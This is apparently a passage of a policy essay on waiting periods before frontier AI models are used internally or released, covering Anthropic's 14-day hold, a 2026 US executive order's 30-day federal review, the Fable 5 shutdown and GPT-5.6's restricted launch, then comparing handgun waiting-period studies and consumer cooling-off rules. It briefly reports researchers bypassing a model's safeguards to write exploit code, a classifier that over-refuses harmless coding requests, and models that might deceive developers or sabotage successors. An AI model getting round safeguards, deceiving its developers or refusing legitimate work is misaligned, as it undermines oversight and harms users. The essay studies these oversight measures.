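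Häggström rejects this reasoning on moral grounds. He argues that anyone on course to destroy the world should take every chance to delay or avoid doing so, whatever competitors do. Amodei would reply that a safety-minded company has more influence when it leads, because rivals copy a leader's practices, though he concedes that being ahead also accelerates the whole field. The dispute is partly about how rivals respond to Anthropic's lead, which may be worth protecting if they copy its practices but makes the danger arrive sooner if they mostly speed up.

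Anthropic has already withdrawn a larger promise under competitive pressure. Its Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in 2023, committed the company to pause training more capable models if its safety measures fell behind. In February 2026, the month of the first 24-hour hold, Anthropic replaced the policy with a version without that commitment. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told *Time* magazine that it made little sense for the company to bind itself alone while competitors raced ahead.

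Such a promise is easy to keep while the danger is remote, but harder when models are powerful and rivals are close, which is also when it would do the most good. The 14-day wait has the same weakness, since Anthropic could end the experiment whenever it liked, and under recursive self-improvement each day of delay would set it back further. The wait is still easier to keep than the old promise because it has a fixed end and the setback is fairly predictable. Anthropic has also accepted larger delays since February. Besides postponing pretraining, it paused the general release of new frontier models until its misuse filters improve. Voluntary delay is therefore possible despite competition, but Anthropic chooses when to delay and for how long.

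A law would solve the problem only among the companies it covers. After an earlier call by Anthropic for a pause, Noah Giansiracusa, a mathematician at Bentley University, told Scientific American that there was "zero chance" of a slowdown and named Elon Musk as someone who would never agree to one. His objection is strong against voluntary restraint but much weaker against a legal requirement with penalties. Foreign developers are harder to bind by law, and Anthropic has said that a meaningful slowdown would need agreement among "multiple well-resourced labs at or near the frontier, in multiple countries", according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI*.

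The AI Futures Project nevertheless thinks the United States could safely slow down alone for a while. It estimates that the United States leads China by about four to eight months in raw capability. But much of China's progress comes from training on the outputs of American models and using algorithms that Americans discovered, so the group estimates that China would need about a year to catch up if American progress stopped. A delay of 3.5 to 5 months is well under a year but could use up a four-month lead. The group adds that American companies cannot yet protect their models from a determined state. China might therefore get stronger models sooner if the race speeds up, whereas a delay spent on security could lengthen the American lead.

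### Who has to decide on day 15

Anthropic's promise doesn't require anyone to test the model during the wait or to make a decision when it ends. The company may begin using the model for capabilities research on day 15 either way. Staff may well run tests during the two weeks, and the results could lead the company to wait longer. But the rule's guaranteed benefit is a slower pace. It doesn't by itself raise d in the earlier cost test, the chance that the wait exposes a harm and changes the decision.

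There is a reasonable case for keeping the wait fixed rather than making it depend on a safety assessment. Anyone with the right records can check whether a developer waited the required number of days, but deciding whether a model is safe enough takes judgment. The AI Futures Project expects companies to press assessors to find their models safe, and notes that a hostile government could use such judgments to punish a company it disliked. A fixed wait treats every developer alike. It also works when nobody knows how to test for the danger, as may often be true of a model far more capable than any before it.

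Amodei's proposed law would go further than Anthropic's experiment. An agency could lengthen the waiting period, and another of his principles would let the government block the training or internal use of a model that posed an unacceptable risk. CyberScoop reports that he suggested the federal Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence as the body to decide when a pause is warranted. These powers would give the government a reason to examine the model before the waiting period ended. But the default would still favor the developer, because if the agency lacked the staff to investigate, the developer could start using the model to build its successor on schedule.

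annawang's design comes closer to an examination. Staff could use a new version only for safety testing until the wait ended, which would prevent the kind of early accident that the 14-day promise allows. The wait would start at 10 days and might rise to 90, because some problems, such as those that emerge when many copies of a model work together, take longer to surface. In an emergency, the auditor could let the developer use one named version early to deal with a specific incident, for instance a repaired model that could stop a harmful one. A standards body or the legislature would then confirm or revoke the permission. The waiver is narrow, and the developer cannot grant it to itself.

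In *Anthropic & OpenAI should release their secret internal models*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026) proposes that no model may help build its successor until the public has used it for at least 90 days. Public use would test a model on far more varied work than any testing team could arrange, and a popular model could quickly produce the millions of samples needed to catch very rare behavior. The rule would also prevent a developer from using a secret model to build its successor, because the 90 days would begin only with public use.

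A model that is too dangerous to release poses a difficulty. Patel answers that if a company cannot trust its safeguards with ordinary users, it has even less reason to trust the model to help build its successor. He compares keeping such a model for internal research to leaving a pit bull at home with a baby because it is too dangerous for the park. The argument is persuasive for models that might sabotage their successors.

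The case for waiting is weaker when the risk is misuse. A model that follows instructions faithfully might help a terrorist design a weapon and still be safe with a small group of trusted researchers. Patel would give developers time to build safeguards before release, and would let public versions refuse to help with frontier AI research so that foreign rivals could not use them for that purpose. But if a developer could never make a model safe enough for the public, his rule would permanently ban the use of that model in capabilities research, regardless of the length of the waiting period.

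## The US government's 30-day window before release

Federal review applies when a model leaves the company, which is later than the waits on research use. Under an executive order that President Trump signed on June 2, 2026, developers may give federal agencies access to their most capable models for up to 30 days before other organizations receive them. This is not formally a mandatory waiting period, because participation is voluntary and 30 days is a maximum, so a company could offer one day or none. But within weeks officials had forced one company to withdraw its best models and persuaded another to hold back a launch, which gave developers good reason to treat review as compulsory.

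### How 90 days became 30

The push for a federal review came after Anthropic announced in April that it was limiting the release of Mythos Preview because the model could find and exploit software flaws. According to Michigan Public's *Trump signs AI safety order seeking voluntary review of new models*, this alarmed some federal officials and led the White House to back safety measures it had previously resisted. Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026) reported that by early May, some officials wanted the government to see new models first, without having the power to block them.

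LaCasse's *Unpacking the White House executive order on frontier AI, cybersecurity* cites a Politico report of three camps, whose views ranged from wanting tighter restrictions to wanting none. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth sought tighter restrictions because foreign adversaries might turn the models into weapons. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and the White House chief of staff, Susie Wiles, favored voluntary government access to models before release. David Sacks, an investor who had left his post as the White House's AI czar in March, wanted to protect innovation.

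The May draft gave agencies up to 90 days. Trump planned to sign it on May 21 in front of technology executives, but called off the event hours beforehand. Axios' *Anti-"doomer" feedback derails Trump's AI executive order* (2026) reports that Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg and Sacks had all spoken to him since the previous night. Gizmodo's *Here’s the Executive Order on AI That Gave Trump Cold Feet*, which printed the leaked draft, reports that Sacks argued that companies were already cooperating, that a federal review could slow them down and give China an edge, and that a voluntary review might one day become mandatory. Trump told reporters that he did not want to endanger America's lead over China.

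One industry source raised a narrower objection to the length, telling Axios that a company sharing a model with the US government for up to 90 days might be unable to share it with allied countries that wanted to run their own safety tests.

But the industry was not united. OpenAI supported the draft, according to Semafor, and Steve Bannon and more than 60 other conservative leaders had urged Trump to sign it. Some industry figures wanted a 14-day window. The Record's *White House unveils pared-back AI executive order* and the lobbying firm BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026) both report this request, but neither names the companies behind it.

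The signed order allowed up to 30 days. BGR found only one other notable change, which added the Secretary of Commerce to the chain of officials the agencies must consult. Axios' *Trump dodges AI rules for now with latest executive order* credits Sacks with keeping the framework voluntary when others pushed to make it mandatory, and with helping secure a clause against licensing. But the leaked May draft already had both features, so the last round of bargaining changed little except the number of days. Sean Cooksey of BGR, a former counsel to Vice President Vance, called the result "a minor win for the tech industry".

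Thirty days looks like a compromise between 14 and 90 days. The arguments reported in the press were about China, innovation and the fear of later regulation. They had little to do with how long it takes to test a model, which should determine the length of a review.

### What the order provides

The White House's signed order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, applies to "covered frontier models". Agencies must develop a classified process for measuring how capable AI models are at cyber operations, and the director of the National Security Agency decides which models pass the threshold. Cyber capability is the only criterion, so a model that could help someone design a pathogen, or that deceived its own developer, would be covered only if it also passed that threshold.

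Federal agencies get access first, under rules that protect the developer's secrets. The developer and the government then jointly choose "trusted partners", who receive the model early so that they can strengthen the security of critical infrastructure. The order does not require agencies to run any particular test during the 30 days, write a report or even use the model. It also states that it does not create any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement".

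The six features from the first section show how little the order settles.

| Feature | The June 2 order |
|---|---|
| Start of the clock | Up to 30 days before the developer's planned release to trusted partners |
| Length | No minimum; at most 30 days |
| Visibility | Federal agencies, under confidentiality rules |
| Stop power | None |
| Default at expiry | Not stated; the developer remains free to release |
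| Waiver | None needed, because a developer can decline to take part |

The 30-day window is counted back from the date on which the developer plans to release the model to its partners. The release goes ahead on that date unless the developer changes its mind. If an agency found a serious flaw on day 29, it could ask for more time, but the order gives it no right to any. Agencies can stop a release under this order only by persuading the developer, so the window's value depends on how willing the developer is to listen.

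The order's text places the 30-day window before release to "other trusted partners", though several news reports describe it as 30 days before public release. The public may wait much longer than those partners. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to partners on April 7. If the order had existed then, the window could have opened no earlier than March 8, when Anthropic's staff had already been using the model for 12 days.

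### The withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic released two versions of its next model on June 9, a week after Trump signed the order. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was open to everyone. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and only selected partners could use it, for defensive security work. On June 12, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to block all foreign nationals from using the models, including its own foreign employees. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it shut both models down for every customer.

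Officials had tried to prevent the release. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* quotes an Axios passage in which an official said the administration had asked Anthropic to pause but "was unsuccessful". The new order gave officials no way to require a pause, so they used export controls, which are laws on sending sensitive technology abroad. By then, millions of people had begun to rely on the model.

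The immediate cause was a report by Amazon researchers, who had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. They used it to make the model identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, write code that exploited a flaw. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic objected that the government's letter gave no details and that other public models could find the same flaws. It added that applying this standard to everyone would essentially halt new releases.

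Anthropic restored Fable 5 on July 1, 19 days after the shutdown. In *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic reports that it trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique in more than 99% of cases but also refuses harmless requests more often during ordinary coding. It also reports that every model it tested, including some much weaker ones, could write the same exploit. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, reports that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick confirmed the easing of the controls and said the government had spent the time working with Anthropic.

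If Anthropic's account is right, the shutdown did more harm than good, because users lost a widely used model for almost three weeks and the fix blocked something attackers could already get elsewhere. But Anthropic is an interested party, and officials had a second reason for the delay. According to the Axios report that Transformer quotes, an official said the model should stay locked down until the government had hardened its own security systems, perhaps within a few weeks. The June order gave agencies 30 days to begin that work. A delay can help with this even if nobody learns anything new about the model, because defenders can use the time to repair their own software. No published evidence shows how much they repaired before July 1.

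Anthropic says that the US government, the UK's AI Security Institute, private firms and its own staff spent thousands of hours in total attacking Fable's safeguards in the weeks before launch, but the bypass that worried officials came from Amazon. Anthropic had warned that such narrow bypasses were likely, so the earlier testing may not have failed. The dispute was over how serious a bypass must be to justify stopping a release, and the government and the company had not agreed on a standard in advance. Anthropic has since begun drafting one with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. It would score a bypass on how much capability it adds, how many tasks it works for, how easily an attacker could use it and how easily others could discover it.

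### The limited release of GPT-5.6

Two weeks after the shutdown, the White House offices for cybersecurity and for science and technology policy asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to government-approved partners. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) describes this as the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its launch. Lutnick wanted to be sure that every relevant part of the government had tested and approved the model.

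OpenAI complied. It gave a preview to around 20 companies on June 26, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026), and released the model to the public on July 9. The 13-day delay was one day shorter than some in the industry had sought in May, but its length was not fixed in advance. OpenAI launched after the government gave its approval, Fortune (2026) reports. Under a fixed window, a company would at least know when its wait would end.

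There is some evidence that OpenAI used the time. According to Fortune, its chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company made many changes during its talks with officials, which he called a "collaborative back and forth". OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* says that outside experts would keep attacking the safeguards during the preview, and that the company wanted to learn whether the safeguards got in the way of legitimate work. Twenty companies can judge this better than a testing team can. It is harder to tell from Altman's description whether the changes made the model safer or mainly satisfied officials.

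OpenAI also said it did not want to repeat the process. It argued that this kind of process should not become the long-term default because it keeps the best tools from users, businesses and the people who defend computer systems. This is a drawback for a rule meant to improve cybersecurity, because the 20 chosen companies could look for flaws in their own software while defenders elsewhere waited.

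### A framework that companies had to memorize

The order gave agencies 60 days to design the voluntary framework, and an official confirmed on August 3 that it was complete, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. The White House then declined to publish it. Axios' *Scoop: Trump AI framework lacks public incident reporting guidelines* (2026) reports that officials showed the final text to selected companies at a meeting in early August but did not let them scan or photograph it, so the companies have had to rely largely on memory.

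Some of the framework's contents leaked. Axios' *Scoop: Inside Trump's AI framework* (2026) reports that it covers only closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, and does not clearly define "state-of-the-art". A closed model runs on its developer's systems, while the developer of an open model publishes the weights. Excluding open models is hard to justify on safety grounds, because nobody can recall their weights after release, whereas the government showed in June that it can have a released closed model switched off. Review before release is therefore most valuable for open models. Their exclusion would matter less if they always lagged far behind closed models, since the public would already have had similar capabilities for some time.

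Secrecy weakens the window in other ways. A company that was not at the meeting may decline to take part because it does not know what it would be agreeing to, a worry Semafor found in the industry. Stan (2026) argues in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* that the arrangement favors large companies, which have read the rules, over open-source developers, most of whom were not invited. A coalition of groups from the left and right has asked the White House to publish the text.

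Secrecy also keeps outsiders from objecting before a decision takes effect. Affected groups learn of the slow rulemaking that McCubbins and colleagues described only because agencies announce it. During the 30-day window, outsiders do not know which models are under review, what counts as a pass or when the 30 days began. The framework also has no process for publicly reporting harm that a model causes before its release.

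The framework's text was still secret on September 10, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. In October, *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) noted that outsiders could not determine, among other things, whether companies may share models with foreign governments. An industry source had raised the same question about the May draft. The Information reported in November that the administration was still refusing to release information about the framework.

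### Licensing without published rules

Critics on the left and right argue that the government has created a licensing system without admitting it. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, also by Conner, points out that officials now influence which standards a model must meet, who gets it early and when the public may have it. No statute gives them these powers. Companies can still refuse a request, but Anthropic reportedly lost its models within days of refusing one, and OpenAI agreed to the next request.

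The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion from the other side of politics. When Trump signed the order, its author predicted that the voluntary program would be involuntary in practice, and on June 26 declared the prediction correct. Transformer is less opposed to licensing itself and accepts that private companies should not decide alone what risks society bears. It objects that the government acted without a formal test or an agreed threshold, and only after customers had the model.

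Conner also warns that officials could show favoritism by approving one political party as a trusted partner and refusing the other, or by holding back a company's model while a rival connected to the president's family releases its own. He gives no evidence that either has happened. But Anthropic was already fighting the Defense Department in court over military uses of its models, so outsiders could not easily tell a security decision from a punishment. Published criteria would help them tell the difference.

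The legal basis is also weak. An analysis on Just Security argues that the administration could not lawfully have required preclearance without a statute, and that courts would quickly have blocked an attempt. An essay on the Harvard Law Review blog examines whether export-control law could support the June directive. A Biden-era rule would have created the control category covering model weights, but the Trump administration rescinded that rule in May 2025. Anthropic complied with the directive and settled the matter within three weeks, so no court ruled on these arguments.

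In a post quoted by the law firm King & Spalding, the White House denied that the government was conducting oversight of AI models, saying such "government overreach" would chill free speech and innovation. A source told Axios that officials intervened over GPT-5.6 because it had "Mythos-like" capability, not because they had suddenly become stricter. On this account, officials improvised because two unusually dangerous models arrived before the framework was ready.

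The dates support part of that defense, since both interventions took place before August, while agencies were still designing the framework. Two cases are also a small sample. But if the finished framework stays secret, it gives companies no assurance that officials will act differently next time. The critics have good reason to say that practice differed from the order's text. The order lets a developer release its model if the government does nothing, but in June and July OpenAI waited for permission, so government inaction would have kept the model off the market.

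### Models that only the company can use

During a delay before release, a developer can keep benefiting from its model, perhaps by using it to build the next one, while the public cannot use it and may not know what it can do. Patel's demand that companies release their secret models reflects a worry about this gap. A review that widened it could leave society less prepared.

How much the 30-day review delays a release depends on when it starts. Anthropic's staff had Mythos Preview for 42 days before partners received it, and a testable version of Mythos 5.2 existed at least 47 days before release. If agencies had received each model on the day staff began to use it, the review would have finished before either release. The review adds delay only when it starts late or runs past the planned release date. Officials had already previewed GPT-5.6's abilities but still asked for a restricted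 launch, and the public waited an extra 13 days.

Even a full 30-day delay has a limited effect. If a company finishes a better model every 90 days and each release is delayed by 30, the public falls a third of a generation further behind. Because the wait is fixed, the lag stays the same with each later release. The delay matters more when models improve faster, because more progress happens in 30 days.

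A developer can also publish information about a model before the public can use it. OpenAI published GPT-5.6's test results, prices and system card on the first day of the restricted preview. People therefore knew roughly what the model could do 13 days before they could use it, though outsiders could not check the company's figures. A rule could require this kind of disclosure at the start of every review, which would answer much of the objection without shortening the wait. Under the secret framework, officials learn more about new models but the public does not.

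More seriously, the window doesn't cover models that a company keeps for internal use, like Anthropic's Model 2. A developer that expects a long and unpredictable negotiation might keep more of its models internal. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI did this in the summer. Anthropic worked to restore Fable 5, and OpenAI's Altman promised to make GPT-5.6 generally available "as fast as we can", because both companies earn their money from customers. That incentive would weaken if using a model internally became worth more than selling it.

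### Proposals with a power to refuse

Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed in July that models be reviewed up to 30 days before release. Several members of Congress have focused instead on who can block a release. According to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026), three major proposals, none of which is law, would each create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models.

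Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act departs furthest from the June order, because it would require approval before a developer releases an advanced model. The regulator could then block a release, which it cannot do under the June order, and a model would stay unreleased until it was approved. The regulator's speed would also matter far more, because a shortage of staff would delay good models, with no fixed end to the wait unless the law set a deadline for an answer. The 30-day waiting periods for drug trials and mergers are a middle course, in which the plan may go ahead unless the regulator objects in time.

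The other two proposals add different things to the power to block. Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal safety standards, so a regulator could face the same argument over severity that Anthropic and the government had in June. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside AI companies, where they could examine models before anyone planned to release them and might see ones like Model 2 that a release-based window misses. But most of its measures would take 18 months to start.

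Conner, a critic of the administration, wants Congress to give the president a temporary power to restrict models, with mandatory disclosure, court review and a possible override by Congress. Anthropic, the target of the administration's shutdown, also supports a legal power to block unsafe releases if the process is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". Both object to the government blocking a release without publishing its grounds or allowing an appeal.

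The administration still prefers voluntary commitments. On December 3, leaders of its AI task force and the AI companies set deadlines for four goals in a nonbinding accord, according to Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026). The companies are to hire external safety auditors by the end of the month. Reuters reports that the accord covers six companies and that minimum standards for their internal controls are due by January 31, 2027. Auditors who know a company's systems could start work on a model well before the 30 days begin, which would make the window more useful. But the accord creates no legal power to delay a release, so a company can still launch on its chosen date if an auditor objects.

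## Waiting periods for buying handguns

When US states make handgun buyers wait, often nobody reviews the purchase again during the wait, whereas somebody can at least test an AI model while it awaits approval. Koenig and Schindler (2018) explain in *Impulse Purchases, Gun Ownership and Homicides* that the buyer chooses a gun, passes a background check, pays, and receives the gun some days later. These laws provide the best measurements of the effect of delay alone, because states have introduced and repealed them at different times and the government records causes of death.

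In January 2024, six states and the District of Columbia had waiting periods for all firearms, and four states had them for certain types such as handguns, according to *Trends and Disparities in Non-fatal Firearm Injuries among Working-Age Adults*. The waits lasted from 3 to 14 days. Some states also require a permit to buy a gun, which takes time to get.

When a waiting period ends, the default can be that the buyer does not get the gun. *Looking Down the Barrel of a Loaded Gun* (Edwards, Nesson and colleagues, 2018) reports that in at least some states, the dealer completes the sale and the buyer has to come back for the gun. A buyer who loses interest therefore goes without one. The federal background check has the opposite default. According to *Firearm injury hospitalizations and handgun purchaser licensing laws*, the check normally takes minutes, but the sale can go ahead if it is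 still unfinished after three business days.

### How researchers compare states

Researchers use other states to estimate what a state's death rate would have been without its waiting period. Suppose a state introduces a waiting period and its gun homicide rate falls from 6.0 to 4.5 per 100,000 adults, a drop of 25%. Over the same years, the rate falls by 10% in states that didn't change their laws. If the first state's rate would also have fallen by 10% without the waiting period, it would have reached 5.4. The actual rate is about 17% lower than that, and researchers attribute the difference to the law. They call this method difference-in-differences because it subtracts one change from another.

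*Handgun Waiting Periods Reduce Gun Deaths* (Luca, Malhotra and Poliquin, 2017) applied this method to every change in state waiting-period laws from 1970 to 2014, adjusting for alcohol consumption, poverty, income, age and other factors. Waiting periods reduced gun homicides by about 17% and gun suicides by 7% to 11%, depending on the adjustments. Homicides by other means did not change significantly. This suggests that killers did not switch weapons. It also makes a general decline in violence a less likely explanation, since that should have reduced both kinds of homicide. But the margin of error is wide, as the paper's figures imply a 95% range of roughly 5% to 28% for the reduction in gun homicides.

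The method fails if something else changed in the same states at the same time, and background check laws often changed along with waiting periods. In February 1994, the federal Brady Act required background checks on people buying handguns from licensed dealers and imposed a five-day wait to allow time for the checks. The Act is a useful test because Congress, rather than the states, chose the date. Luca and colleagues counted 19 states where the Act created a new waiting period, and they again found 17% fewer gun homicides, along with 6% fewer gun suicides.

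However, all 19 states got new background checks together with the wait. To separate the two effects, the analysis depends heavily on eight states that got the checks without a new wait, because they already had a waiting period or could run checks instantly. Without adjustment for background checks, the estimated fall in gun homicides is about 10% and could easily be due to chance.

An earlier study of the same law, Ludwig and Cook's *Homicide and Suicide Rates Associated With Implementation of the Brady Handgun Violence Prevention Act* (2000), found a clear effect only on gun suicides among people aged 55 or over, according to Edwards and colleagues. Luca and colleagues classify 16 states differently from Ludwig and Cook, and believe their own record of which states already had waits is more accurate. They may well be right, but their result depends on how those 16 states are classified,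 so it is less secure than two matching estimates of 17% make it seem.

Trends in gun deaths may also have differed between states before their laws changed. Wisconsin repealed its 48-hour wait in June 2015, but *Imperfect Synthetic Controls* (Powell, 2026) shows that the state's rate of handgun suicide was already rising compared with eight states that kept their waits. A simple comparison would therefore attribute deaths to the repeal that might have happened anyway. When Luca and colleagues account for each state's own long-term trend, the fall in gun homicides shrinks to about 12% in their fullest model, and the fall in gun suicides almost disappears.

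Donohue, Cai and Ravi (2023) point out in *Age and Suicide Impulsivity* that when states adopt a law at different times, the usual calculation can be wrong because it sometimes compares late adopters with early ones, where the law's effect may still be growing. They instead compared each state that changed its law only with states whose laws stayed the same. This reduced the estimated fall in gun suicides from 7% to 3.3%.

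These problems probably affect the homicide estimates more than the suicide estimates. Edwards and colleagues tested whether past death rates predicted which states adopted a delay. Past homicide rates predicted adoption in 12 of 27 versions of the test, while past suicide rates did so in only two, about as many as chance would produce.

### Why suicides fall more reliably than homicides

Edwards and colleagues studied the years 1990 to 2013 and counted permit requirements as delays. In the published version, they report 2% to 5% fewer gun suicides, no significant rise in suicides by other methods, and no significant change in homicides. In the working version, they also examined killings by spouses and partners separately, because a wait seems most likely to interrupt an angry impulse in those cases, and found no effect there either.

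A likely reason is that most offenders never face the wait. Around 80% of criminal offenders report getting their guns through secondary or illegal markets, according to research that Edwards and colleagues cite. A person in a suicidal crisis is more likely to go to a licensed dealer, and the crisis is often short. In one study, 70% of people who had survived a nearly fatal attempt had deliberated for less than an hour. People are much more likely to survive a suicide attempt when they don't have a gun at hand, and the vast majority of survivors later die of causes other than suicide. A wait that outlasts the crisis can therefore prevent a suicide rather than only delay it.

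But a wait can directly prevent only suicides with newly bought guns, which are a small minority of gun suicides. Edwards and colleagues cite a study in Tennessee and Washington in which 5% of people who died by gun suicide had obtained the gun within the previous two weeks. In New Hampshire, at least 8% of the guns used had been bought or rented within the previous week. If waits prevent 3% of all gun suicides, they prevent roughly 40% to 60% of those involving newly obtained guns. In the earlier cost test, d is therefore high for these purchases, even though nobody reviews them. This estimate is rough because the local studies are small.

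Koenig and Schindler found that a wait might prevent homicides in a different way, by reducing handgun sales. After President Obama's re-election and the shooting at Sandy Hook Elementary School in late 2012, Americans bought record numbers of guns for about six months, many because they feared stricter gun laws or wanted to protect themselves. The delay laws predated this surge, so they were not a response to it. Handgun sales, measured through background checks, were 14% lower in states with delays than the pattern elsewhere would predict. They found no sign in Google searches that people in those states were less interested in buying guns.

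In the version published in 2023, Koenig and Schindler report that homicide rates were also 2% lower in the delay states during the surge. In their 2018 draft, they estimated 3% and linked many of the additional deaths in other states to arguments, including domestic ones. Most of these buyers had probably not planned to hurt anyone. The delay may have kept a gun out of a later quarrel by discouraging an impulsive purchase, which is different from giving an angry person time to calm down. Koenig and Schindler call the draft's evidence about arguments suggestive, and Edwards and colleagues found no such effect on killings by partners, though a study of annual state figures could miss an effect as small as 2%.

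### The size of the effect and the length of the wait

The newest study, *The Effects of Waiting Periods on Firearm Suicides in the U.S.* (Hadah, Compta and Saffouri, 2026), found a much larger effect on suicide. It used county records from 1959 to 2019 and found 12% fewer gun suicides after states adopted waits. That is more than the share of suicides that involved newly bought guns in the local studies, though waits might also reduce gun ownership in general. When states repealed their waits, gun suicides rose by 4.5%, but suicides by other methods rose by 12.6%. Repealing a wait has no obvious way of increasing suicides by other methods, so something else was probably changing in those states. Hadah and colleagues acknowledge that the estimates for adoption may include the effects of other policies, such as background checks and spending on mental health.

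Researchers also disagree about which age group benefits most. Donohue and colleagues found a 6.1% fall in gun suicides among people aged 21 to 34 and no clear effect in older groups, which fits the idea that younger people act more impulsively. Hadah and colleagues found their largest effect, 40%, among people aged 55 and over.

Researchers also disagree about whether longer waits work better. Edwards and colleagues found that waits of a week or more did no better than waits of between 48 hours and a week, but Hadah and colleagues found that each extra day reduced gun suicides further. The first result is easier to explain if most suicidal crises pass within a day, though Edwards and colleagues warn that it rests on changes in only a few states.

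Arnold and Priestley (2025) found that waiting periods reduced gun suicides by about 5%, according to ICPSR's *Mandatory gun purchase waiting periods lower suicide rates*. Buyers can avoid some waits by driving to another state, and the effect was largest in counties at least 50 miles from a state without a waiting period.

*State Policies Regulating Firearms and Changes in Firearm Mortality*, a broader analysis of state gun laws, is less encouraging. It estimates the effects from the fifth year after a law takes effect. Its best estimates for waiting periods are close to zero. For gun homicides, the 95% range runs from a fall of 13% to a rise of 14%, which excludes a fall of 17%.

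| Study | Gun suicides | Homicides |
|---|---|---|
| Luca and colleagues | 7% to 11% fewer | 17% fewer gun homicides |
| Edwards and colleagues | 2% to 5% fewer | No significant change |
| Koenig and Schindler | Not estimated | 2% fewer during the surge in sales |
| Donohue and colleagues | 3.3% fewer | Not estimated |
| Arnold and Priestley | About 5% fewer | Not estimated |
| Hadah and colleagues | 12% fewer | Not estimated |
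| *State Policies Regulating Firearms and Changes in Firearm Mortality* | 2% fewer, not clearly different from zero | 1% fewer gun homicides, not clearly different from zero |

In January, the research organization RAND (2026) published the fifth and final scheduled edition of its review of gun policy research, which covers 207 studies of 18 types of policy. Napoletano (2026) reports in *What 30 years of US gun policy research actually reveals* that the review finds moderate evidence that waiting periods reduce gun suicides and total homicides, but only limited evidence that they reduce total suicides and gun homicides. These ratings describe the strength of the evidence, not the size of the effect. The homicide ratings are odd, because a gun law should reduce total homicides mainly by reducing gun homicides.

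The most credible estimate is a fall of 2% to 5% in gun suicides, since several methods produce it and it fits what researchers know about newly bought guns. The estimated 17% fall in gun homicides is much less certain. Even the smaller effect could justify a waiting period, because it would mean fewer deaths and most buyers would be delayed by only a few days. But researchers have measured the drawbacks poorly. RAND's *Growing Evidence About the Effects of Gun Policies Provides Needed Information* (2020) noted that there was little evidence on defensive and recreational gun use, and Napoletano reports that this is still true. A week's wait could be dangerous for somebody who wants a gun because of an immediate threat.

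### Which decisions about AI are similar

A waiting period works without any review when the harm would come from one person's short-lived impulse and that person has no quick way around the delay. Nobody has to find a fault in the plan, because by the end of the wait the person no longer wants to carry it out. The delay does not stop someone who gets a gun illegally or someone who has planned a killing for months and can wait.

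Some decisions about AI systems are similarly impulsive. On the day a rival announces a new model, a chief executive might decide to launch a competing one a week early and skip the remaining tests. News and the fear of missing a chance also drove the rush to buy guns in late 2012. After a three-day wait, the rival would still be there, but the executive may be less willing to skip the tests.

Anger after an incident can have the same effect. Suppose a safety filter blocks an important customer's harmless work, and a furious manager orders engineers to switch it off. A two-day wait could easily change that decision. But a wait would be harmful when the company needs to shut down a dangerous system or restore a safeguard, because the harm would continue in the meantime. A sensible rule would therefore delay only changes that weaken protection. It could also copy the gun dealer's default, so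 that the order lapses unless the manager confirms it after two days.

A company that has spent months training a model and planning its release is very different from an impulsive handgun buyer, because its commercial reasons for the release do not fade in two weeks. The gun studies therefore give little support to Anthropic's 14-day wait or the government's 30-day window as cooling-off periods.

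Long plans can still contain impulsive decisions, usually late in the process. A leader may suddenly bring the launch forward, cancel a scheduled test or overrule the safety team. A company could require a short wait only for these changes, which would add no delay when the plan goes as intended. No gun study measured decisions inside organizations, so this is an argument by analogy. The evidence from state borders also suggests that such a wait would achieve little if the leader could make the same change through a team that does not have to wait.

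## Cooling-off periods in consumer law, abortion law and assisted dying

Waiting periods for guns seem mainly to help people in a short crisis. Laws on doorstep sales, abortion and assisted dying also give people time to reconsider, but most of the people they cover have already decided, and few change their minds.

### The right to cancel a sale

The US Federal Trade Commission adopted its Cooling-Off Rule in 1972 after many complaints about high-pressure door-to-door sales. Customers at home could not end a sales pitch by walking out, as they could in a shop, and witnesses described salesmen who stayed until polite people signed to get rid of them. According to the FTC, anyone who spends $25 or more away from a seller's usual place of business can cancel within three business days for a full refund. The European Union gives consumers 14 days to withdraw from purchases they make online,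 by telephone or on the doorstep. For goods, the EU period starts at delivery, while the American one starts at the sale.

*Written Notice of Cooling-Off Periods*, by the law professor Jeff Sovern (2014), reports a survey of American businesses on how often buyers use their right to cancel. Sovern's assistants called 1,875 firms in 2010, and 155 of the 200 that agreed to answer said they gave customers written notice of a right to cancel. Most were home improvement contractors. Of the 155, 35% said that buyers never cancelled within three days, and another 29% put the figure below 1%. Only 3% said that a tenth or more of their buyers cancelled. The firms that refused to answer may have been pushier sellers with more cancellations, but a 1981 survey for the FTC also suggested that cancellations were rare. In that survey, 100 sales executives estimated that customers cancelled about 0.3% of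 contracts within three days.

In another 1981 survey for the FTC, none of the people who had bought something in this way had used the rule, perhaps because 78% were very satisfied. But 82% did not receive the item until the three days were over, so most could not judge it in time to cancel. In Michigan, only seven of the 68 people who complained to a state consumer office about doorstep sales had tried to cancel within three business days. Sovern told The Philadelphia Inquirer that buyers don't realize they want to get out until it is too late.

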